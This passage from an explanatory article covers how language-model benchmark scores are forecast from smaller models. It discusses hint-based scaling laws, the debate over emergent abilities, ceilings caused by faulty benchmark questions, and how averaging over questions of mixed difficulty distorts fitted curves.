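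Hints that make a benchmark easier can improve forecasts only if they help more capable models more. As a control, the researchers replaced the model's answer with the correct one in a share H of cases. Accuracy rises with H, but two models that both score zero without help get identical scores at every value of H. The researchers prove that hints of this kind can never improve on a forecast from the original scores.

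Other forms of help fit the same framework. *Hinted Scaling Laws* treats pass@k as a hint whose level rises with k. Forecasts from pass@k were generally better than those from a fit to the original scores, but worse than the average of truncation and masking. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues instead fine-tuned a family of models (trained them a little further) on varying amounts of data from the task, then fitted a law with the amount of data as a variable.

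### The Delphi ladder

The clearest test used Delphi, an open series of models from 447 million to 25 billion parameters, trained with 3×10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. On 256 GSM8K questions, every model trained with less than 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%, and the model trained with 10^23 scored 25.9%. With half the words of the solution given as a hint, every model trained with at least 9×10^18 FLOP scored above 7%.

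Logit mixing gave the best forecasts. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the reference solution in its prompt. The joint formula, fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, predicted the score of the 10^23 FLOP model to within 3 points, a 1,000-fold extrapolation. A logistic curve fitted to the same models' original scores was 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. When fitted to only the three smallest models, the logistic curve predicted too high a score, as one would expect when the data hardly constrain the curve.

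Across nine choices of which models to fit, the hinted forecast had a mean error of 3.3 points and a largest error of 6.6 points. These figures depend on averaging three training runs at each level of compute below 10^23 FLOP. With one run at each level, the mean error was 10.2 points.

The other two kinds of hint worked less well on this ladder. Models below 10^22 FLOP scored at most 12% under truncation, even when they saw the entire solution. For extrapolations beyond tenfold, forecasts were substantially too low with masking and substantially too high with truncation. Averaging the two gave good forecasts, but mostly because their errors cancelled, which may not happen on another benchmark.

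Another method predicts the loss on GSM8K's worked solutions first, then converts that loss to accuracy. Fitting both steps to the small models still gave a forecast near zero, 16 to 24 points too low, because the conversion was also fitted to near-zero scores. Adding eleven stronger models from other sources fixed the conversion. But the 10^23 model lies near the steepest part of the conversion curve, so small errors in the predicted loss still produced large errors in accuracy.

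### Could the exponential form follow the Delphi scores?

*Hinted Scaling Laws* compares hints with a logistic curve and does not test an exponential, so its results are mainly evidence about what happens when scores are near zero. However, its reported scores allow a rough check of the exponential.

The simple form with no guess floor can't fit both the small and large models' scores. In the most favourable case, the scores rose steadily from 0.5% at 3×10^18 FLOP to 2% at 10^21. The curve through those two points has b = 0.05 and reaches only 4.6% at 10^23 FLOP, 21 points below the actual 25.9%. A curve through 2% at 10^21 and 25.9% at 10^23 has b = 0.23, but it predicts 0.13% at 10^20 FLOP, and no model scored below 0.5%.

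With a small floor added, the exponential form can describe both the low scores and the later rise. For g = 1.5% and b = 0.37, a curve through 25.9% at 10^23 FLOP gives 5% at 10^22 and stays within 0.1 percentage points of the floor at 10^21 and below. GSM8K answers are numbers, so a floor of this size may come from lucky guesses at common values.

It could not have forecast that rise. A curve with the same floor and the same b, but which starts rising at ten times the compute, would fit the models up to 10^21 FLOP just as well and would predict 5% for the 10^23 model. More precise measurement would not have helped, because the researchers already had about 49,000 attempts at each level of compute below 10^23 FLOP, enough to measure a 1% pass rate to within about 0.05 points. PassUntil would have given the same scores. Tiny pass rates help with forecasting only if they are the start of the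 curve that the larger models will follow, and here they seem to be mostly floor.

### Beyond Delphi

The same researchers applied truncation and masking to families of released instruction-tuned models, including Qwen and Gemma. The benchmarks were AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard expert questions. Across these families and Delphi, the median error fell from 21 points with the logistic curve to 4.3 with hints.

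The gap was widest where the logistic curve had almost nothing to fit. On AIME, a logistic curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points. Hints gave the better forecast of the largest model in 17 of 19 main comparisons, but these left out cases in which every model scored above zero. That exclusion favours hinting, and the comparisons don't show how much hints help once the small models' scores have begun to rise.

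Delphi is also the only one of these families that its developers built as a scaling ladder. Models in the other families may differ in training as well as size, and hints can affect them in unexpected ways. For example, with logit mixing, smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored larger ones at intermediate hint levels. The larger models gave their own preferred tokens higher logits, so the same hint level overrode their choices less often. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely removed the reversal and reduced the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose this fix after seeing the problem.

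All three kinds of hints also require correct solutions. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers generated these with stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They kept a question from Humanity's Last Exam only if a model could solve it correctly, and this requirement and other filters left 176 of 2,500 questions. A developer training the strongest model yet would want forecasts for questions that no existing model can solve, and people would have to write the solutions to those questions.

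## Can the formula follow a sharp rise?

The exponential formula can follow some sharp rises, including one of the best-known cases of a sudden new ability. It fails on benchmarks where improvement speeds up as models grow. The two kinds of rise can look alike on an ordinary plot of scores, and small models' scores may not be enough to predict which one will occur.

### What researchers meant by emergence

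In defining emergent abilities in 2022, Wei and colleagues described scores that stay near random up to some critical scale and then rise well above random. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. GPT-3's scores then jumped at about 2×10^22 FLOP and LaMDA's at about 10^23. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

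In their 2023 reply, Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had labelled on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring methods that give no partial credit. One requires the answer to match the target exactly, and the other requires the correct option to have the highest probability. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of tokens that would have to change to correct each answer, the jumps became gradual improvements. Testing on more problems also showed that the smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the sums, scored above chance.

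Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and called it incomplete at best, because jumps also occur on classification tasks. They had found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores were still flat, but they could not tell from the loss where the scores would rise sharply. Hu and colleagues objected that a smoother measure doesn't explain the sudden rise in exact-match accuracy, which is the number people want to forecast.

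### Ten tokens, all or nothing

Suppose an answer is 10 tokens long and the model has to get every token right. Modest gains per token then add up to a steep climb in the score:

| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 98% | 0.2 | 82% |

The exponential form already includes this effect. For a ten-token answer, the share of fully correct answers is exp(−10 × loss per token), so if the loss per token follows a power law, the answer's length multiplies the constant a by ten. This shifts the curve to the right on a plot against the logarithm of compute without changing its steepness. With b = 0.3, a ten-token answer needs about 2,150 times as much compute as a one-token answer to reach the same score. Accuracy on long answers seems to rise more suddenly because small models still score near zero on them,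 while the same models would score well above zero on one-token answers.

For accuracy to rise from 5% to 60% over a hundredfold increase in compute, b must be 0.38, close to the value that the fits of Krajewski and colleagues seem to imply for GSM8K. For the same rise over a tenfold increase, b must be 0.77.

The formula can fit some real jumps that steep. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) recounts a case described by Deep Ganguli and colleagues, in which GPT-3 models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition. All sizes of GPT-3 were trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their parameter count. The exponential curve through the first two scores has b = 0.78 and forecasts 72% for the largest model, 8 points too low. A logistic curve through the same two scores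 forecasts 99%.

The close match is partly luck. If the 1% is rounded, the true score could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the exponential forecast anywhere from 81% to 63%. Still, the formula can follow a jump this sharp.

### Straight, slowing and accelerating curves

Hu and colleagues plot log(−log y), which gives a straight line if the exponential formula holds, and sort benchmarks by how their curves bend away from that line. A convex curve flattens as it falls because scores improve more slowly than the formula predicts. A concave curve gets steeper, which they call accelerated emergence.

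Suppose one model scores 1% and another trained with ten times the compute scores 5%. The straight line predicts 14% after the next tenfold increase. A score of 10% would make the curve convex, and 30% would make it concave.

They looked for accelerated emergence in eight BIG-Bench tasks that test whether a model can pick up an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. In one, the model has to rewrite 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and in another it has to treat a minus sign as a plus, so that 10 − 10 is 20. Each model saw four worked examples and then tried each question repeatedly, following the PassUntil method.

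Five of the eight curves were concave, and the other three lacked usable scores from the smallest models. The researchers say that only the date rewriting task improved smoothly from the smallest model up, and they call the other curves "a bit twisty". They also noticed scores worsening with scale on the two-digit arithmetic task, but did not explain why.

This is weak evidence for a general pattern. Each task had only 20 questions, so one or two easy questions can account for most of a small model's average score. Each series had at most seven models, and the researchers did not test whether a straight line would also fit within the error bars.

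A small guess floor can produce the same bend. An exponential curve with a 1.5% floor fits the Delphi models' GSM8K scores. If someone left out the floor and computed b from the curve's values at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, they would get 0.15 for the first step and 0.34 for the second, and would conclude that progress was accelerating. Lucky guesses are less likely when the answer is a whole date or list, but Hu and colleagues did not fit a floor to check.

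### Two theorems about the bend

Multi-step reasoning was a popular explanation for sudden jumps, since a model that must get every step right scores nothing until all the steps are fairly reliable. But Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the exponential form, the chain's curve bends the other way. It is convex, or straight if every step improves at the same rate. At any scale, the chain's −log(pass rate) shrinks at the average of the steps' rates, weighted by each step's share of the total, and the slowest steps come to dominate that average. The curve's second derivative is the weighted variance of the rates, which can't be negative. A chain of many steps can still look sudden on an ordinary plot, as the ten-token answer does. The theorem only rules out chains as a cause of rises faster than the exponential form allows, and it assumes that the steps stay the same as models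 grow. That assumption fails if a model discovers a shorter solution.

Their second theorem concerns circuits, which are parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. Suppose a model has several circuits that can each solve a question, and that each one's success rate follows the exponential form:

1. Each circuit is a straight line on the plot, with its own height and slope.
2. The model's success rate is that of its best circuit, so its curve follows whichever line is lowest at each scale.
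3. Where two lines cross, the one that takes over is always the steeper, so the curve can only bend downwards.

Hu and colleagues call this majority voting, although their formula takes the best circuit. In a made-up example, circuit A is a crude shortcut with a = 3 and b = 0.1, and circuit B is a general method with a = 30 and b = 0.5. The last column extends the exponential curve that fits the first three scores.

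| Compute | Circuit A | Circuit B | Model's score | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | practically 0% | 5% | |
| 10 | 9% | 0.008% | 9% | |
| 100 | 15% | 5% | 15% | |
| 1,000 | 22% | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 74% | 74% | 30% |

Hu and colleagues fitted a smoothed two-circuit curve to their tasks, and it followed the scores more closely than the plain exponential did. But it has four constants to the exponential's two, and they chose it after seeing the concave curves. They did not use it to forecast the scores of a held-out model, and they call their validation of the idea superficial. They also did not look for the circuits inside the models. By their theorem, competing circuits produce a concave curve, but a concave curve may have other causes.

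### Why early scores miss a change of regime

In the table above, the first three scores lie exactly on circuit A's curve, and they would be the same if circuit B did not exist. The fit would stay perfect if the developer trained fifty more models in that range or measured each score to ten decimal places. No method that uses these scores alone can predict whether the model will reach 74% or 30%. A broken power law (BNSL) can represent the bend, but the data don't determine where to put it.

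Hu and colleagues themselves warn that a curve fitted to early improvement may stop applying once a stronger, still unknown circuit takes over in a large enough model, and they consider this a safety concern.

Researchers have forecast some breaks by studying their causes. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a power law for how much text a model has to see before it forms induction heads, components that continue a repeated sequence by copying what came after it last time. The law depends on batch size and context length, and it held across three random seeds.

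*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) predicts an abrupt change in how many facts a model learns, at a point that depends on model size. When a small amount of fact-rich text is mixed into ordinary web text, a model with limited capacity gains more by using that capacity for the web text. It learns almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times, until the model is large enough or the facts are common enough. The critical share of fact-rich text falls with model size M as 1/M^(α+1), where α is the exponent in the power law for loss on web text. If α is 0.3, a model ten times larger can learn the facts from a share about 20 times smaller.

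In both cases the researchers knew which ability they were waiting for. A developer fitting a curve to benchmark scores usually doesn't.

### Do real breaks exist?

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* has some of the strongest evidence that scores on some benchmarks start to rise only partway through training. It tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on twelve benchmarks throughout training. On eight, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models stayed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2.

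A loss threshold would be useful for forecasting, since loss is easy to extrapolate, but the threshold is hard to find in advance. The same researchers trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and none of them rose clearly above chance on those four benchmarks, so someone with only those models would not have known that a loss of 2.2 mattered. The threshold also depends on the training text and the tokenizer, so it doesn't carry over to other developers' models.

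*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found much the same in models that had to recall a sequence from earlier in their input. Models of different sizes gained one such ability when their loss fell to about 0.065, though on another measure the smallest model did not fit the pattern. The threshold can fail to predict a jump when the training data change. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who continued training Llama 2 on Basque text. One version also got 20% English text. Both versions reached almost the same loss on Basque, but only the one with English jumped on the downstream tests, by eight points.

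Random variation between training runs also causes breaks. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned the general method and one that had not. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure based on loss.

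They found the same split in a language model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B 80 times, each time with different random values, and continued training on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. Some runs scored near 0% because they never learned to answer in the required format, and the others scored about 25% or more. Every run with the 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the format.

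These are small or partly reset models, because nobody can afford to train 80 frontier models. But the result matters for a developer with one run at each size. If a skill has a 50% chance of appearing at each of four sizes, all four models will lack it about 6% of the time, and a curve fitted to their scores will be flat. Forecasting such a benchmark requires two curves, one for the chance of success and one for the score of a successful run.

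*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces such jumps to models learning which earlier tokens to attend to. The study used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. On a task of repeating a sequence of numbers, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, and sooner on average. In a given run, the probability of the right token rose sharply between two saved checkpoints, just as the model learned the attention patterns. Copying the patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the gain.

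Each of those tasks was a single prompt, where a jump should be easiest to see. A benchmark averages over many questions, and if they depend on different skills that appear at different scales, the average will probably rise smoothly. It will jump if every question depends on the same skill, as MMLU questions did on the ability to use the answer format.

Some scores fall before they rise, and an exponential curve can't follow that shape. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions by difficulty. On the hardest questions, performance got worse with scale before it improved. One was about where heat "doesn't flow from", and small models favoured the option that would be right without the "doesn't". On the easiest questions, performance rose, dipped and rose again. The two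 trends roughly cancelled out until the easy questions began to improve again, and overall accuracy climbed quickly. Wu and Lo judged by eye where the climb happened and measured difficulty using the models below that point, so a developer who had not yet reached it would have to guess which models to use.

### Where the two sides stand

The evidence against sudden emergence now comes from much larger samples. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang examined 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones in 2025, and found no sharp transition on any of them. The curves were continuous, though many were wavy or U-shaped. This is good evidence about the average model, but a developer is forecasting one model family. If each family jumps at a different scale, pooling thousands of models will blur the jumps into a gradual slope.

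Berti and colleagues think some jumps are real, and they criticise the 2023 reply. They argue that counting the tokens that need changing is a poor measure of arithmetic, because answering 2724 instead of 9724 counts as only one wrong token. They also object to the reply's cutoff for calling a trend emergent, a score of 100 on an index of how abrupt the rise is, because four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5. They would rather test whether a jump is real by looking for a change inside the network that explains the new ability, and they acknowledge that most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list have had no such test.

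The two sides are closer on forecasting than on emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2024 that the Brier score, a continuous measure that had made some jumps disappear, did not make multiple-choice results track compute any better. Lourie and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity of benchmark trends but do not eliminate it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists checks for anyone claiming that an ability has emerged, including switching to a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. A developer can track a continuous score or an internal measure on small models before any jump appears, but only for an ability someone has already thought to look for.

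## What happens when scores approach the ceiling?

The simple exponential form always levels off at 100%, but real scores usually level off lower. A ceiling term c can lower the curve's limit, but small models' scores provide almost no information about the right value of c.

### Why real ceilings are below 100%

Some benchmark questions have the wrong answer in the key, so a model that answers them correctly gets no credit, however large it is. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the exam's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In virology, 57% of the questions checked had errors, and about a third had the wrong option marked as correct.

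Other questions are missing information or answer options. One MMLU econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include, and the law questions don't specify that US law applies. Some chemistry questions ran over several lines in the source, and whoever extracted them turned part of the question into option A and lost option D.

Older benchmarks have similar problems. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested several leading models on samples from fifteen of them, then read every question that at least one model got wrong. On GSM8K, they removed 26 of 300 questions as badly written and corrected one answer, or 9% in all, although their introduction puts the error rate at 5%. On DROP, a reading test, they removed 41 of 250 questions and corrected six answers, or 19% in all. Reading tests have many errors because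 nobody can list every acceptable answer to an open-ended question. These counts are lower bounds, since the researchers did not check questions on which every model agreed with the key.

A third limit comes from the models' training data. Xu and colleagues give this as a reason to expect a ceiling, since a model cannot recall a fact that its training text never contained. A developer can raise this ceiling by adding text, so the ceiling for one model ladder may not apply to the next.

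The share of faulty questions doesn't directly determine the ceiling, because a model can match the key on a faulty question by luck, by reading an ambiguous question the way its writer did, or by having seen the question and its answer in training. On four of the fifteen benchmarks, including GSM8K, Vendrow and colleagues found that the share of faulty questions was larger than frontier models' error rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all of MMLU's virology questions and 91% on the sound ones, so it must have matched the key on more than a third of the faulty ones.

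If a share e of the questions is faulty, and an otherwise perfect model matches the key on a share m of those, then

ceiling = 1 − e·(1 − m)

For MMLU as a whole, e is 6.49%. The ceiling is 93.5% if the model never matches a faulty key and 95.1% if it matches one a quarter of the time, as it would by guessing randomly among four options.

Some of the mistakes that remain on a plateau are real model errors, not faults in the answer key. After Vendrow and colleagues removed the faulty questions, no model they tested in January 2025 got a perfect score on most of the benchmarks. In one question that most of the models failed, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink", and the model must choose whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. Larger models may learn to answer questions like that one, but they cannot fix a wrong key, and a curve fitted to the overall score does not distinguish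 the two kinds of mistake.

### Scores in late 2026

Frontier models have reached the flat part of the curve on many benchmarks, including some that were new or very hard a year or two ago. The scores in the table come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, which also lists results for competing models and an earlier OpenAI model.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-6 Astra | Other models listed |
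|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 96.0% | 92.6% to 95.3% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | research-level mathematics | 97.6% | 73.2% to 87.8% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | abstract puzzles | 98.5% | 97.5% to 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | harder abstract puzzles | 95.0% | 89.2% to 92.5% |
| ExploitBench | exploiting known software flaws | 100% | 70% to 78.5% |

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is large enough to obscure most of the differences between models near the ceiling. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in its own tests. In *GPQA Diamond*, the testing company Vals AI explains that it no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated, and the research group Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion in *RIP classic benchmarks*.

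Developers also stop publishing scores once a benchmark has saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several frontier models have passed 90% on MMLU, and that the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 leave out both MMLU and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It adds that developers may omit scores for other reasons, such as cost. The missing results would show most clearly where the curve levels off.

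A ceiling can also move when a benchmark's owner corrects the questions. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrections and 7 removals in Tier 4, which had 50 problems before the update. If all 19 had wrong answers in the key, a perfect model would have scored about 62% on the old version, though some of the errors may have been milder. A ceiling fitted to scores on the old version would have been wrong for the new one, on which GPT-6 Astra missed about one problem.

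### A ceiling the small models do not reveal

Suppose the true scores on a benchmark follow

y = 0.8·exp(−2C^(−0.4))

The ceiling is 80%, and guessing earns nothing. A developer trains two small models, which score 10.8% at C = 1 and 36.1% at C = 10. The simple formula fits both scores exactly with a = 2.22 and b = 0.34. Its forecasts for larger models are much too high:

| Compute | True score | Forecast from the simple formula |
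|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.3% | 62.7% |
| 1,000 | 70.5% | 80.7% |
| 10,000 | 76.1% | 90.6% |

Taking logarithms shows why the two small models didn't reveal the ceiling. For the true curve, −log y = 2C^(−0.4) + 0.223, where 0.223 is the ceiling term c. This term makes up 10% of the total at C = 1 and 22% at C = 10, so a slightly larger a and a slightly smaller b can compensate for leaving it out. At C = 1,000 it makes up 64%, and no a and b that fit the small models can compensate for that.

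Adding c to the formula does not solve the problem, because a curve with almost any ceiling can pass through both scores. The next table shows curves with four different assumed ceilings, each with a and b fitted to the same two models. The middle column gives each curve's predicted score for a third model at C = 3.2, about halfway between the first two on a logarithmic scale.

| Assumed ceiling | Score at C = 3.2 | Forecast at C = 1,000 |
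|---|---|---|
| 70% | 23.0% | 64.4% |
| 80% | 22.6% | 70.5% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 75.9% |
| 100% | 22.2% | 80.7% |

The four curves' forecasts differ by 16 points, but their predictions for the third model differ by less than one. On a benchmark the size of GSM8K, the chance error in the third model's score is 1.2 points, and cutting it to 0.2 points would take about 44,000 questions. Testing a larger model would be far more informative. At C = 100, the four curves predict scores from 55% to 63%, so one model trained with that much compute would rule out most of the range.

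The 80% ceiling in this example is low. With a ceiling of 95% and the same a and b, the simple formula would forecast 86.5% at C = 1,000 against a true score of 83.7%, an error of under 3 points. The error from leaving out the ceiling is therefore modest when a benchmark has a few bad questions, but becomes serious when it has many. Leaving out the ceiling matters most when the target model already scores near the top, as GPT-4 did on the easiest HumanEval problems.

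### Do the extra terms improve forecasts?

Xu and colleagues tested what the guess floor and the ceiling term each contribute. They fitted four versions of the formula to their smaller models and forecast the 70-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks. These are the errors in percentage points, on the questions that the method treated as predictable:

| Version | BBH | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
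| Neither term | 8.90 | 3.33 | 4.30 |
| Ceiling term only | 10.40 | 3.96 | 4.40 |
| Guess floor only | 2.15 | 1.50 | 3.85 |
| Both terms | 0.54 | 0.84 | 1.26 |

The version with both terms did best on all three benchmarks, and the floor mattered more than the ceiling. On BBH, adding the floor to the simplest version reduced error by nearly 7 points, and then adding the ceiling reduced it by another 1.6. Without a floor, the ceiling term made the forecasts slightly worse every time.

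MATH gives the cleanest comparison of the four versions of the formula. The method discards groups of questions whose fitted constants look unreliable, so changing the formula can change which questions are in the test. The share it kept ranged from 48% to 57% on BBH but was 77% for all four versions on MATH, so the differences on MATH probably come from the curves themselves. However, a guess floor should matter least on MATH, because models have to write out their answers and can seldom get one right by luck. Xu and colleagues estimate the floor, g, from the data instead of setting it to the chance score, so on MATH it may be giving the curve more freedom to fit the low end.

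Xu and colleagues fitted each curve to a group of questions whose pass rates rose in similar ways. Questions within a group tend to start and stop improving together, which makes a floor and a ceiling easier to locate than in an average over thousands of mixed questions. These results therefore do not show that the extra terms would help a developer who fits one curve to a whole benchmark.

The fitted ceilings also reflect more than faulty questions. Xu and colleagues require c to be below 1, which allows a ceiling as low as 37% when g is zero. When they tightened the limit to 0.5, which keeps the ceiling at 61% or higher, the average forecast error over their eight benchmarks rose by about 0.7 points. Allowing lower ceilings for some groups therefore improved the forecasts. Bad questions alone are unlikely to hold a whole group below 61%, so c probably also reflects slow or irregular progress.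 On some BBH questions, they found that performance fluctuated and improved little with more compute.

Krajewski and colleagues tested a ceiling on whole benchmarks. Their main formula leaves it out because accuracy, unlike loss, can in theory be perfect. The version in their appendix is

−log Q = A/C^α + E

where the ceiling is exp(−E). On seven of their twelve benchmarks, the fit put the ceiling at 100%. These are the other five, with errors in percentage points on the larger held-out models:

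| Benchmark | Fitted ceiling | Error without a ceiling term | Error with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 90.3% | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| HellaSwag | 91.2% | 2.98 | 0.79 |
| LAMBADA | 94.7% | 2.58 | 1.70 |
| Winogrande | 77.6% | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| WebQS | 51.0% | 1.66 | 0.28 |

The average error on these five benchmarks fell from 2.0 to 0.8 points. Part of the gain may come from the fitting procedure, which also changed between the two versions. On the seven benchmarks with a ceiling of 100%, the two formulas describe the same family of curves, yet errors on individual benchmarks still differed by up to 0.8 points. But the average error on those seven fell only from 2.1 to 2.0, so the ceiling term probably accounts for most of the improvement on the other five. All the extrapolations were short, so these results are not evidence about long ones.

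### When the fitted ceiling is too low

A ceiling term can also cause the opposite error, a forecast of far too little progress. If scores happen to slow down among the small models, the fitted ceiling may be too low. Some slowing is normal above 37% accuracy even without a ceiling, because the exponential curve is steepest at that point.

In the earlier example, a one-point error in a single score greatly changes the fitted ceiling. Suppose the developer also trains the third model, at C = 3.2, and fits a, b and c to all three scores. With the exact scores of 10.8%, 22.6% and 36.1%, the fitted ceiling is 80%, which is the true value. If the middle model scores one point higher by chance, the fitted ceiling falls to 59%, and the forecast at C = 1,000 is 57% instead of the true 70.5%. If it scores one point lower, the fitted ceiling is 151%, which is impossible. If the developer then limits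 the ceiling to 100%, the fit reduces to the simple formula, which forecasts about 81% at C = 1,000.

Krajewski and colleagues think their fits got the ceiling wrong on Winogrande and WebQS, where all the fitted models scored far from 100%. On WebQS the larger models scored only about 23%, and the fit put the ceiling at 51%. The forecast was still within 0.3 points, because a short extrapolation depends little on where the curve levels off. An accurate forecast one step ahead is therefore no evidence that the fitted ceiling is right. Krajewski and colleagues advise checking that a fitted ceiling agrees with the number of faulty questions in the benchmark.

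Some researchers use the best score so far as the ceiling instead of fitting one. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) does this in an index of benchmark saturation, which rises as the top models become statistically indistinguishable. This is reasonable for judging whether a benchmark can still separate today's models, but it is risky in a forecast because, luck aside, the best score so far is only a lower bound on the ceiling. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best of the other models in OpenAI's comparison scored 87.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored almost ten points higher.

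An audit of the questions can also set the ceiling too low. LabIndex, a website that summarises benchmarks, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of GPQA Diamond's questions may be invalid, which would imply a ceiling of 92%. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, missing about 7 of the 198 questions, although the estimate implies that about 16 are invalid. Either the estimate was too high or the model matched the answer key on more than half of the invalid questions. Expert performance would be an even worse guide to the ceiling, since specialists with PhDs score 65% on GPQA questions, according to Artificial Analysis.

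Scores sometimes level off because of how evaluators run the test. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments, where it acts through a harness, the software that connects it to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its earlier reasoning. A curve that levelled off near 63% with the standard harness would have reflected the harness as much as the models.

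## Why does one curve struggle with a whole benchmark?

A benchmark's score is an average over its questions, and the average of several exponential curves is not an exponential curve. Even if every question followed accuracy = exp(−aC^(−b)) perfectly, a single curve fitted to the whole benchmark could forecast badly. The problem gets worse as questions vary more in difficulty, because models begin to solve easy and hard questions at very different scales.

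### Half easy, half hard

Suppose half the questions on a benchmark have a pass rate of exp(−C^(−0.5)), where C is training compute, and the other half have a pass rate of exp(−20C^(−0.5)). Both curves have the same exponent, but the hard questions need 400 times as much compute to reach any given pass rate. A developer trains models at C = 1 and C = 10 and fits a single curve, exp(−aC^(−b)), to their two benchmark scores, which gives a = 1.69 and b = 0.23.

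| Compute | Easy half | Hard half | True benchmark score | Single curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | practically 0% | 18% | 18% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2% | 37% | 37% |
| 100 | 90% | 14% | 52% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 53% | 75% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 82% | 90% | 81% |

The forecast is 3 points too high at C = 100 and 9 points too low at C = 10,000. Up to C = 10, almost all of the score comes from the easy half, whose progress is already slowing. The hard half lowers the average but does not yet add to its growth, so the fitted exponent is less than half the true one.

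Training a third model makes the forecast worse than it was with two. A straight-line fit to the scores at C = 1, 10 and 100 predicts 67% at C = 1,000 and 78% at C = 10,000. At C = 100, the easy half is close to its limit and the hard half has barely started to improve, so the fit extends a temporary slowdown to larger C.

If the developer calculates b separately for each tenfold increase in C, it goes from 0.23 to 0.19, then to 0.36 and 0.46. Someone whose smallest model was at C = 100 would see progress speeding up, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence, even though every question follows the formula. They found this pattern after fitting only the average over each task's 20 questions, because they thought questions built to test one skill might not differ much in difficulty. If the questions did differ, the mix of difficulties could explain some of the bends without any competing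 circuits.

Their own data show how far apart two questions can be. These are the pass rates of one easier and one harder HumanEval problem for the six smaller models in one series:

| Parameters (billions) | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem | 0.4% | 5% | 35% | 36% | 57% | 80% |
| Harder problem | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.06% | 0.19% | 0.81% |

The pass rate on the harder problem rose 13-fold between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but at 1.5 billion it still contributed only 1% of the two problems' average. A curve fitted to that average therefore describes almost only the easier problem.

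### The averaging gap

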